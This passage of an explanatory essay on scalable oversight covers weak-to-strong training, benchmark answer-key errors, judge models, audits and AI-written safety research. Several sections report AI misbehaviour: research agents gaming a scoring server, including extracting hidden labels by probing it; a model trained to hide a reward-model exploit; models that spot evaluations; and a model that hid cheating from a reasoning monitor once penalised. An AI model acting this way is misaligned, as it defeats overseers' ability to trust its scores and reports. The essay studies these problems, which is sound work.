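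Training for longer makes the student copy more of its teacher's errors. With unlimited labels, a flexible enough student would reproduce its teacher exactly, and PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the labels once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on raters' preferences and 0.15 on language questions, but they needed the correct labels to find that peak.

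Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those questions, so any agreement above 60 percent means the student shares some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student who scores 72 percent agrees with this teacher on 80 questions out of 100. On the other 20, the student must be right 16 times and wrong 4 times to get 12 more questions right than the teacher overall. It has therefore corrected 16 of the teacher's 40 mistakes and repeated 24.

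More labels won't necessarily help. If most of the fractures a teacher learned from came from one hospital's scanner, it may label X-rays partly by the scanner's markings. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows mathematically that a student can fail to improve on such a teacher, even with unlimited labels, when the misleading pattern is more or less common in the data the teacher labels than in the data it learned from.

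Harris and colleagues told a small student model about its evaluator's flaws during training. The model judged whether a user's simple addition was correct, and the training rewarded it for accepting some wrong sums. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers told the model after training that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, it accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without the descriptions.

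Three of the nine training runs showed no such benefit, though, and the developer has to know about a flaw to describe it. In a second test, on political even-handedness, a model trained on slanted articles scored 64.8 percent with descriptions of the slant and 49.8 percent without them. The original model, before training on these articles, scored 82 percent.

### Learning from tasks that people can check

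Developers could avoid bad labels by training a model only on tasks that people can judge well and hoping that its skill carries over to harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes this approach from weak-to-strong training, in which people label the hard tasks unreliably.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. This held for several measures of difficulty, such as the school year a question was written for. Labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so the researchers suggest that it can be better to buy labels for easy questions, even for a developer who cares only about hard ones.

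Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a much less encouraging result by measuring difficulty differently. They used the published scores of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks to rank the questions by how often models failed them. Then they split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The models mostly improved only on neighbouring levels, and on more distant ones they sometimes did worse than before training.

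The two results may be compatible, because Kordi and colleagues also found that different questions are hard for people and for models. A set of questions that people call easy can include many that are hard for models, so training on it covers a wider range of difficulty than it appears to. For oversight, human difficulty is arguably the relevant measure, since developers are limited by which answers people can label. But all these benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so neither study tested tasks that no person can do. The benefit of training on easy examples also faded as the gap in difficulty grew, which is a reason to doubt that easy examples will be enough for such tasks.

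Another approach, *unsupervised elicitation*, uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent with each other according to the model, on the assumption that true answers will be. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

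Worse, the method may find a consistent pattern that isn't the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on data where another pattern was more prominent than the truth. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell when a character in the prompt endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

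The methods also struggled when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, and when some questions had no right answer. Combining methods helped only partly. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better. But a developer without an answer key would see only confident, consistent labels, with no sign that the labels tracked politics.

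### Choosing which labels to trust

Several papers from 2026 keep the weak teacher but try to discard its worst labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its answers is correct. They then train the student only on the highest-scoring answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of their larger students.

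| Task | Teacher | Student trained on unfiltered weak labels | Student trained on trusted weak labels | Student trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering made little difference in the first two cases, where unfiltered labels already worked well. In chess, the student did better than one trained on the same number of correct answers. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, where about 95 percent of the teacher's moves were right. Replacing the wrong moves with the recorded solutions left the result almost unchanged, at 43.6, so most of the student's advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Repeating the process with successively larger models raised the final score to 48.2. But with another family of models, the largest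 student reached only 41.5 percent on chess, compared with 54.5 percent when trained on correct answers.

A trust function has to learn from correct answers to other questions, so it is a kind of track record and has the same weakness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trust functions carried over from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but were less reliable when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

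The most accurate teacher doesn't always produce the most accurate student, either. Suppose a second teacher in the rent example overestimates every rent by £15. Its average squared error is 225, compared with the first teacher's 500. But a straight line can copy that mistake perfectly, so the second teacher's student also has an error of 225, while the first teacher's student has an error of 100. Li and Cai proved that choosing teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them by the errors a student will inherit.

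A weak model may also be more useful as a critic than as a source of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers without having to supply correct ones itself. The strong model then learns to give, without the comments, the answers it would give after reading them.

### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate the search for better methods. They used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

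They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum for exchanging findings, and access to a server that returned the PGR for any predictions it submitted. The agents had none of the correct labels. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse when given detailed instructions on how to do research.

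Many of the agents' methods are ways to select which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. If the student's preference is strong and stable but contradicts the teacher's label, the method treats the label as probably wrong. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the improved student to correct them again. Another method, which scored 0.93, rewards the student for preferring the same reply when the two swap places, which requires no answer key. The researchers could still understand such methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

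Performance on other tasks was mixed. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematical answers and 0.47 for checking code, about double the human-tuned result for code. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's judgement, which was much poorer on code.

The researchers also used the method that had scored 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They blame the way they asked the untrained model for its preferences, which produced signals too weak to correct the labels. The study gives no evidence yet that the approach works on larger models, though one test of one method can't show that it fails on them.

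The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually right.
- Some trained many copies from different random starting points, kept the one with the luckiest score and used it to train the next generation.
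- Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. But even agents that didn't cheat could submit unlimited attempts, which favours methods that happen to suit those test questions. The results in mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new tasks.

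### Where the comparison with people breaks down

All these teachers are small models, and their mistakes may be unusually easy for a stronger model to avoid. Little in a large language model's training teaches it how smaller models go wrong. But it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, misconceptions included, so it may be very good at predicting what a human rater will say and could reproduce the rater's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, and suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for a strong model to see whether the pattern holds.

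Pretraining may also have made the tasks too easy. The student's pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, along with good answers from people who knew more than its teacher. A superhuman model might know things that never appeared as answers in its training data, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues tested this with images, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without category labels. The student did much better than AlexNet. This is encouraging because the weak labels drew out knowledge the student had gained without being given answers. But people can recognise what is in the pictures, so the experiment didn't involve superhuman knowledge.

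The hardest problem is that nobody can calculate a PGR without the correct answers, which researchers also use to decide which methods to keep. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times, though they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until late in the project. Anthropic's agents never saw the correct answers, but every score the server returned contained some information about them. A developer without the answers would have to pick a method that had worked elsewhere, but the agents' best method recovered nearly all of the gap in mathematics and less than half in code.

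A developer with only a few correct labels may do best to save them for testing. Suppose a panel of specialists spends months settling the answers to 200 difficult questions. That is far too few to train on, but usually enough to distinguish a student model with 72 percent accuracy from a teacher model with 60 percent accuracy. This works only if the panel can settle the questions, and no panel could do that for a thirty-year pension forecast.

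## Which evaluation and alignment methods depend most on human judgement

When no panel can settle the right answer, the harm from a mistaken judgement depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose an actuary approves an AI's pension forecast without noticing that it assumes life expectancy will stop rising. If her approval is one grade in a test, the AI's score will be slightly too high, but if the developer trains the AI on her approval, the AI will make the same assumption more often. If the mistake shows up in the fund's accounts within two years, somebody can correct it, but if it takes thirty years to show up, it could affect every version of the AI trained in the meantime.

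### Three questions

This suggests three questions to ask about any method of evaluating or training AI:

1. Must a person judge the content of the output?
2. Does the developer train the model against that judgement?
3. Would an undetected mistake come to light later by other means?

A method is most exposed to human error when the answers are yes, yes and no. The table gives the usual answers, but developers can change some of them. For example, a test becomes a training signal once a developer uses its scores to choose between versions of a model.

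| Method | Must a person judge the content? | Does training use that judgement? | Would a missed mistake come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public preference votes | Yes | Sometimes, when developers tune for the ranking | Rarely |
| Answer keys written by experts | Yes, once, when writing the key | Not usually | Often, if the key is public |
| Expert grading of professional work | Yes | Not usually | Rarely within the test |
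| Judge models | Indirectly, through the labels that calibrate them | Often | Only if people recheck some verdicts |
| Red-teaming and behavioural audits | Yes, in deciding what to look for and what counts as bad | Sometimes, when developers train away what they find | Sometimes, once people use the model |
| Training on human preferences | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| AI feedback under written principles | Partly, in writing the principles and checking the results | Yes, through the AI's verdicts | Often not |
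| Step-by-step supervision | Yes, for each step | Yes | Yes, where someone can check the final answer |
| Reading a model's stated reasoning | Yes, unless another model reads it | Not if the developer keeps it out of training | Sometimes, by comparing it with the model's actions |
| Interpretability | Yes, in saying what a finding means | Not usually | Yes, if researchers test the finding independently |
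| Rewards from automatic checks | No, but people design the check | Yes, through the check | Sometimes, when the product fails in use |

### Votes from the public

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets anyone type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Each vote relies entirely on the judgement of the person who asked the question, and that person may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

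*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) had experts recheck a sample of the public's votes and look up the facts. The experts agreed with the public's choice 72 to 83 percent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The votes compared GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, so we would expect less agreement when the models are more evenly matched.

As in RLHF, more votes don't cancel out tastes that the voters share. In 2024, Arena found that length and formatting affected which answers won, and began publishing rankings that adjust for them. But it can adjust only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and no such feature distinguishes a false claim that most visitors believe from a true one.

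Developers can also tune their models to win votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, reached second place, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Choosing between versions by their ratings is a mild form of training on the votes, and it also favours versions that were rated too high by chance. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average.

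### Answer keys written by experts

When a test has an answer key, the human judgement comes before the test. A specialist decides the right answer once, and a program or a model compares every system's answer with it. This saves much labour, but a mistake in the key affects the score of every system tested.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, contains 2,500 very hard questions contributed by specialists. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions that year. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson, a synthetic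 element. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and that the few short-lived atoms scientists have made hardly count as part of the Earth's matter.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created the exam, later reported lower figures from their own checks. Experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall, and with about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent rises to 25 if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, which is close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted disagreements.

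Reviewers could skip a full check that would take more than five minutes, so some mistakes got through. The selection method probably made this worse. To make the test hard, the organisers kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model's answer will nearly always be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The better the models, the larger the share of faulty questions this filter leaves in the test. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and the models can answer 80 percent of the other 95. The filter keeps all 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones, so 21 percent of the finished test is faulty. If the models can answer 90 percent of the sound questions, the share rises to 34 percent.

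Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, using outside specialists, AI models and their own experts. They certified 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many repairs changed only the explanation that came with the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent on questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, and by about 10 points on the whole test. These gains imply that they changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, though some of those changes were only to formatting.

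One repair to the answer key shows how much judgement is involved. The question described a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because different chip operations can round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is right in theory, but an engineer who had seen rounding cause rejections might still defend the original answer.

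They also used AI models to flag questions where the models disagreed with the key, and considered the models' suggestions when repairing them. This could exaggerate the gains, since models are likely to get a question right if a model suggested the repair. The experts made the final decisions, but if they deferred to a confident model, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often did, the corrected key would contain the model's mistakes.

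The exam's creators have since published *HLE-Diamond*, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it but gives no error rate for its answer keys. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* also describes a continually corrected version, which researchers can switch to once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". If 15 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85 percent, and a model that scores higher has probably learned some of the mistakes.

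Public answer keys do well on the third question, because anyone can recheck them. Within little more than a year of the exam's release, three groups had rechecked its key. But published answers can also leak into training data, so some benchmark makers keep their questions private. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses private sets for office software tasks and hard physics problems. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents independent specialists from finding the mistakes.

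### Experts grading finished work

A legal memo or a sales forecast can be good in many ways, so an answer key is of little use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on real work by professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. With nine comparisons per task, evaluating one model on this subset takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

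The agreement score counts two graders as agreeing fully if their verdicts match, and by half if only one of them declares a tie. The experts scored 71 percent, whereas graders who chose a side by tossing a coin would score 50. To see what this implies about a single expert, ignore ties and suppose that each expert independently picks the better work with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

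$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a *p* of about 0.82, so each expert would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. The true rate could be higher, because a mistake that experts share counts as agreement. Averaging nine comparisons removes much of the independent error but not the shared error.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. The method is therefore least reliable for the models closest to expert level. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with 47.6 percent of its work judged as good as or better than the professional's. It stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy. A grader with an hour may notice a well-designed spreadsheet more easily than a wrong figure in it, though Patwardhan and colleagues didn't test whether this affected the ranking. Nobody uses the work after the benchmark, so there is no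 client who might discover the wrong figure months later.

### Judge models

A *judge model* is an AI model that grades another model's outputs in place of a person. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5 to make grading cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. On the same assumptions as before, it would pick the better work about 74 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for an expert. It agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other companies' models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

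*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) measured an AI judge's errors against doctors' verdicts. Six medical experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked other models' answers to open-ended exam questions as right or wrong, with access to the official answers. Of 743 valid answers, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. Their agreement had a *kappa* of 0.649, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the experts and the judge disagreed on about 116 answers, and that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected, a false positive rate of 16 percent.

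On a small set of control questions, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.921. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they use different samples and statistics, and the researchers had removed one expert whose verdicts stood out. A senior physician who reviewed 74 of the disagreements found that the judge relied more on overlap with the official answer than the experts did. The judge could pass an answer that contained the right phrase but added something false, or one that used a medical term that doesn't exist. Some of the experts' rejections were also debatable, for instance when an answer addressed a valid reading of the question that the exam writers hadn't meant.

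Discovering any of this required experts' labels. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric Match* that judge models exist to save human labour, but measuring whether a judge is reliable takes human labels again. Their method chooses which answers people should label by looking for a sample in which the judge agrees with other models about as often as it does overall. It needed 32.5 percent fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy, but the standard is still human opinion.

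Agreement with experts stops working as a standard once a judge becomes better than the people who calibrate it. If experts pick the better work 82 percent of the time, a perfect judge will agree with an expert only 82 percent of the time. A judge that has learned the experts' shared prejudices could agree with them more often, and a developer who selects judges for agreement would then choose it over the perfect judge.

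A developer might instead compare several judges with each other. This works to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for how capable those models were. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

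Suppose three judges each accept 16 percent of wrong answers, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel accepts only about 7 percent. But if all three make half of their mistakes on the same answers, the panel accepts about 10 percent, and adding more such judges cannot bring the rate below 8 percent.

Artificial Analysis uses panels of three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for its test of long office projects. Only one judge decides each verdict, so the panel spreads favouritism across the three judges but doesn't correct any one judge's mistakes. A model from one of those companies is graded by a judge from its own family about a third of the time, which never happens to other companies' models.

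### Behavioural audits

Red-teamers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and auditors search more broadly for tendencies its developer didn't intend. People have to decide which behaviours to look for and whether a borderline answer counts as a failure. The error that matters most is missing a problem, which researchers can measure by planting problems in a model and checking whether the red-teamers or auditors find them.

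*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test in which four teams were asked to find out what was wrong with a model. It had been trained to exploit the known errors of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to calculate a meaningful error rate, but the result suggests that conversation alone is a weak way to find a hidden aim. In a later test by Anthropic, an AI auditor working alone found the root cause of a planted problem in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42 percent.

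An audit is less exposed to human misjudgement than a preference vote, because any reader can usually recognise that a model is doing something harmful when it helps someone make a weapon. An audit's greater weakness is that the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

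If developers train a model until it passes an audit or any other review, its remaining faults will tend to be ones the reviewers can't see.

### Training on preferences and on principles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends most on human judgement, unless the task has an outcome that someone can check later. The same is true of methods that skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on human comparisons of answers. Debate and weak-to-strong training are meant to limit the damage from flawed judgements, but training still depends on them.

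People can also write general rules and let a model apply them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a list of principles. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replaced human labels about harm when training the reward model. People still labelled which answers were helpful.

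This can correct mistakes raters make out of ignorance. The rater who preferred the reassuring reply about ibuprofen didn't know that the drug can raise blood pressure. She might well have agreed with the principle that a reply should mention relevant risks, and a model that has this information could apply the principle where she couldn't. The person who writes the principle needs to know what a good answer is like, but doesn't need to know the medical facts.

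If the labelling model doesn't know the facts either, the principle won't help, and its mistakes will be consistent across thousands of labels. The trained model can also learn to exploit the labeller, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Ordinary evaluations make it hard to tell whether AI feedback is more accurate than human feedback. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared summarization models trained on each kind. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 71 percent of the time, and those from the model trained on human feedback 73 percent of the time. Because people judged the summaries, the study couldn't have detected an improvement that people don't notice.

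### Step-by-step supervision and stated reasoning

In *process supervision*, people mark each step of a model's reasoning, either in addition to its final answer or instead of it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 of these marks on solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on the marks and another on whether final answers were right, then used each to choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step marks chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the model trained on final answers.

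Marking each step depends more on human judgement than marking final answers does, but each judgement is easier. A person who can't tell whether a ten-page proof works may still see that one line doesn't follow from the line before. She may also approve every line and miss a case that the proof leaves out. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the known final answers provided an independent check on the markers. Without known answers, a developer couldn't tell whether the marks had made the model more accurate or only made each step look more reasonable.

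Developers can also check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating without training on it, since many current models write out their thoughts before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o monitor another OpenAI model during training on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. Models often wrote openly that they planned to cheat, so recognising it took little expertise.

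The second of the three questions matters most here. When Baker and colleagues also penalised the model for reasoning that looked like cheating, the model eventually stopped mentioning the cheating but kept doing it. Before that, the monitor had worked because nothing in training rewarded the model for getting past it.

Even without that pressure, the written reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. An overseer could fully understand an explanation that omits the hint and still not know why the model answered as it did.

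### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity so they don't have to trust what it writes, but a person still has to interpret that activity. A researcher might collect the passages that most strongly activate one unit in the network, notice that they all mention bridges, and label it the bridge unit. The label could be wrong if the unit also responds to tunnels and ferries, which weren't in the passages she read.

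In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activated each of more than 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. A model then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity, and the explanation's score was the accuracy of that prediction. Only about a thousand explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

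Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also checked whether a unit with a high-scoring explanation responded to all the relevant words and no others, and whether changing the unit's activity changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the units they described had little or no effect on behaviour.

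This counts against those explanations but is encouraging about the method, because researchers can discover mistakes without anyone needing better judgement. If a researcher thinks she has found the unit for bridges, she can amplify it and see whether the model starts producing text about bridges. A confirmed finding still covers only part of what the model does, so someone who finds one mechanism for deception and switches it off can't conclude that there isn't another.

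### How much machines already do

A fair objection is that human judgement now matters less than all this implies. People grade few of the answers in current benchmarks, and none in the nine tests that make up Artificial Analysis's main index. Automatic checks have also replaced human raters as the source of rewards in much of the training for mathematics and programming.

| How the index scores answers | Weight in the index | Tests |
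|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 40% | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2, AutomationBench-AA |
| A judge model compares the answer with a known one | 25% | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond |
| A judge model applies written criteria or picks the better work, sometimes alongside tests | 35% | AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0, GDP.pdf |

There is also evidence that language models annotate text as well as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, followed the same written instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than 165 crowd workers did. The models also disagreed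 with one another most on the texts that divided the students, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement both among people and between people and models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically override a model's when the two disagree. That seems right for tasks like theirs, where disagreement often means that the instructions are vague. Their study also suggests that judge models can already replace the typical paid rater in reading and sorting text. But the students could understand everything they were asked to classify. If a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, that is reassuring when people are usually right, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on tasks where a whole profession shares a mistake. Judge models also don't match human agreement in every subject. The doctors in Lasik and colleagues' study agreed with each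 other much more than the judge agreed with them.

Automated benchmarks still depend on human judgement, but mostly at an earlier stage, when people write the grading criteria. The judge for GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, sees the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the document itself. If nobody wrote a criterion about a footnote that reverses the main finding, an answer that ignores the footnote can pass. The judge for AA-Briefcase, a test on office projects, can't open the sources either, so it is reasonably told not to fail a citation for that reason alone. As a result, a precise reference to a passage that doesn't support the answer's claim may earn full marks.

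Automatic checks also remove the human judge. Their main weakness is the gap between what they check and what people want, because training rewards a model for exploiting that gap, as when it cheats on programming tests.

Moving human judgement to this earlier stage makes it easier to check. A developer who relies on 33,000 comparisons can't give each one much thought, whereas several specialists can examine every answer key in a 1,000-question benchmark, and outsiders can challenge the keys for years. A mistake in a key does more damage than a mistaken comparison, but someone is much more likely to find it. The objection is therefore strongest for crisp tasks, where people can settle a standard in advance and a machine can apply it.

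For fuzzy tasks, people have to anticipate what a good answer should contain. An expert writing criteria for a pension report can list the sections it needs and the errors that earlier reports made, but not an assumption that she and her colleagues have never thought to question. A judge model that applies her criteria perfectly will therefore approve a forecast that relies on that assumption, as she would.

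## Judging safety research written by AI

Developers increasingly use current AI models to research how the next ones will behave. If that research contains an assumption nobody thinks to question, as the pension forecast did, developers could release a dangerous model believing it is safe. They may be unable to check the evidence they rely on.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

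凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic reached these figures. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The estimate of Anthropic's reliance on Claude therefore also depends on Claude's judgement.

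OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25 percent). Both companies' figures cover AI research in general, not just safety research.

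People can read only a fraction of what the agents produce. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its staff work. If that ratio held for each researcher, a researcher who only reviewed would have less than three hours for each day's worth of output. 凤凰网 reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

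### Wrong without sabotage

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues examined a plan for making increasingly capable AI safe. Under this plan, a developer's current model and its human researchers gather evidence about the next model and use it to estimate the probability that the model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the next model, which then helps assess its own successor.

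This plan could fail because a scheming model sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that even if no model is trying to deceive anyone, the research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers can't measure directly whether an advanced model is safe, so they have to infer it from proxies.
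2. That inference is a fuzzy task on which people make systematic mistakes.
3. Reviewers will find the mistakes in AI-written research especially hard to catch.
4. The field can't safely correct those mistakes by deploying models and seeing what goes wrong.

Nobody can safely give a model the chance to seize control of a power grid, so researchers test its honesty, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and study weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. These proxies are most clearly needed for severe harms, since milder faults show up in ordinary use, as GPT-4o's flattery did within days.

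Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal, and a new method finds it. They must judge how likely the method is to find a goal that a much larger model developed on its own. No answer key exists, and experts can reasonably disagree. Splitting the question into smaller ones would help, but somebody would still have to decide how relevant the small model is to the larger one. AIs that do research may also begin to invent the scores that other research tries to raise. People devised PGR, the score that Anthropic's nine agents tried to raise. If an AI devises such a score and reviewers miss a flaw in it, the flaw will affect all the work that uses the score.

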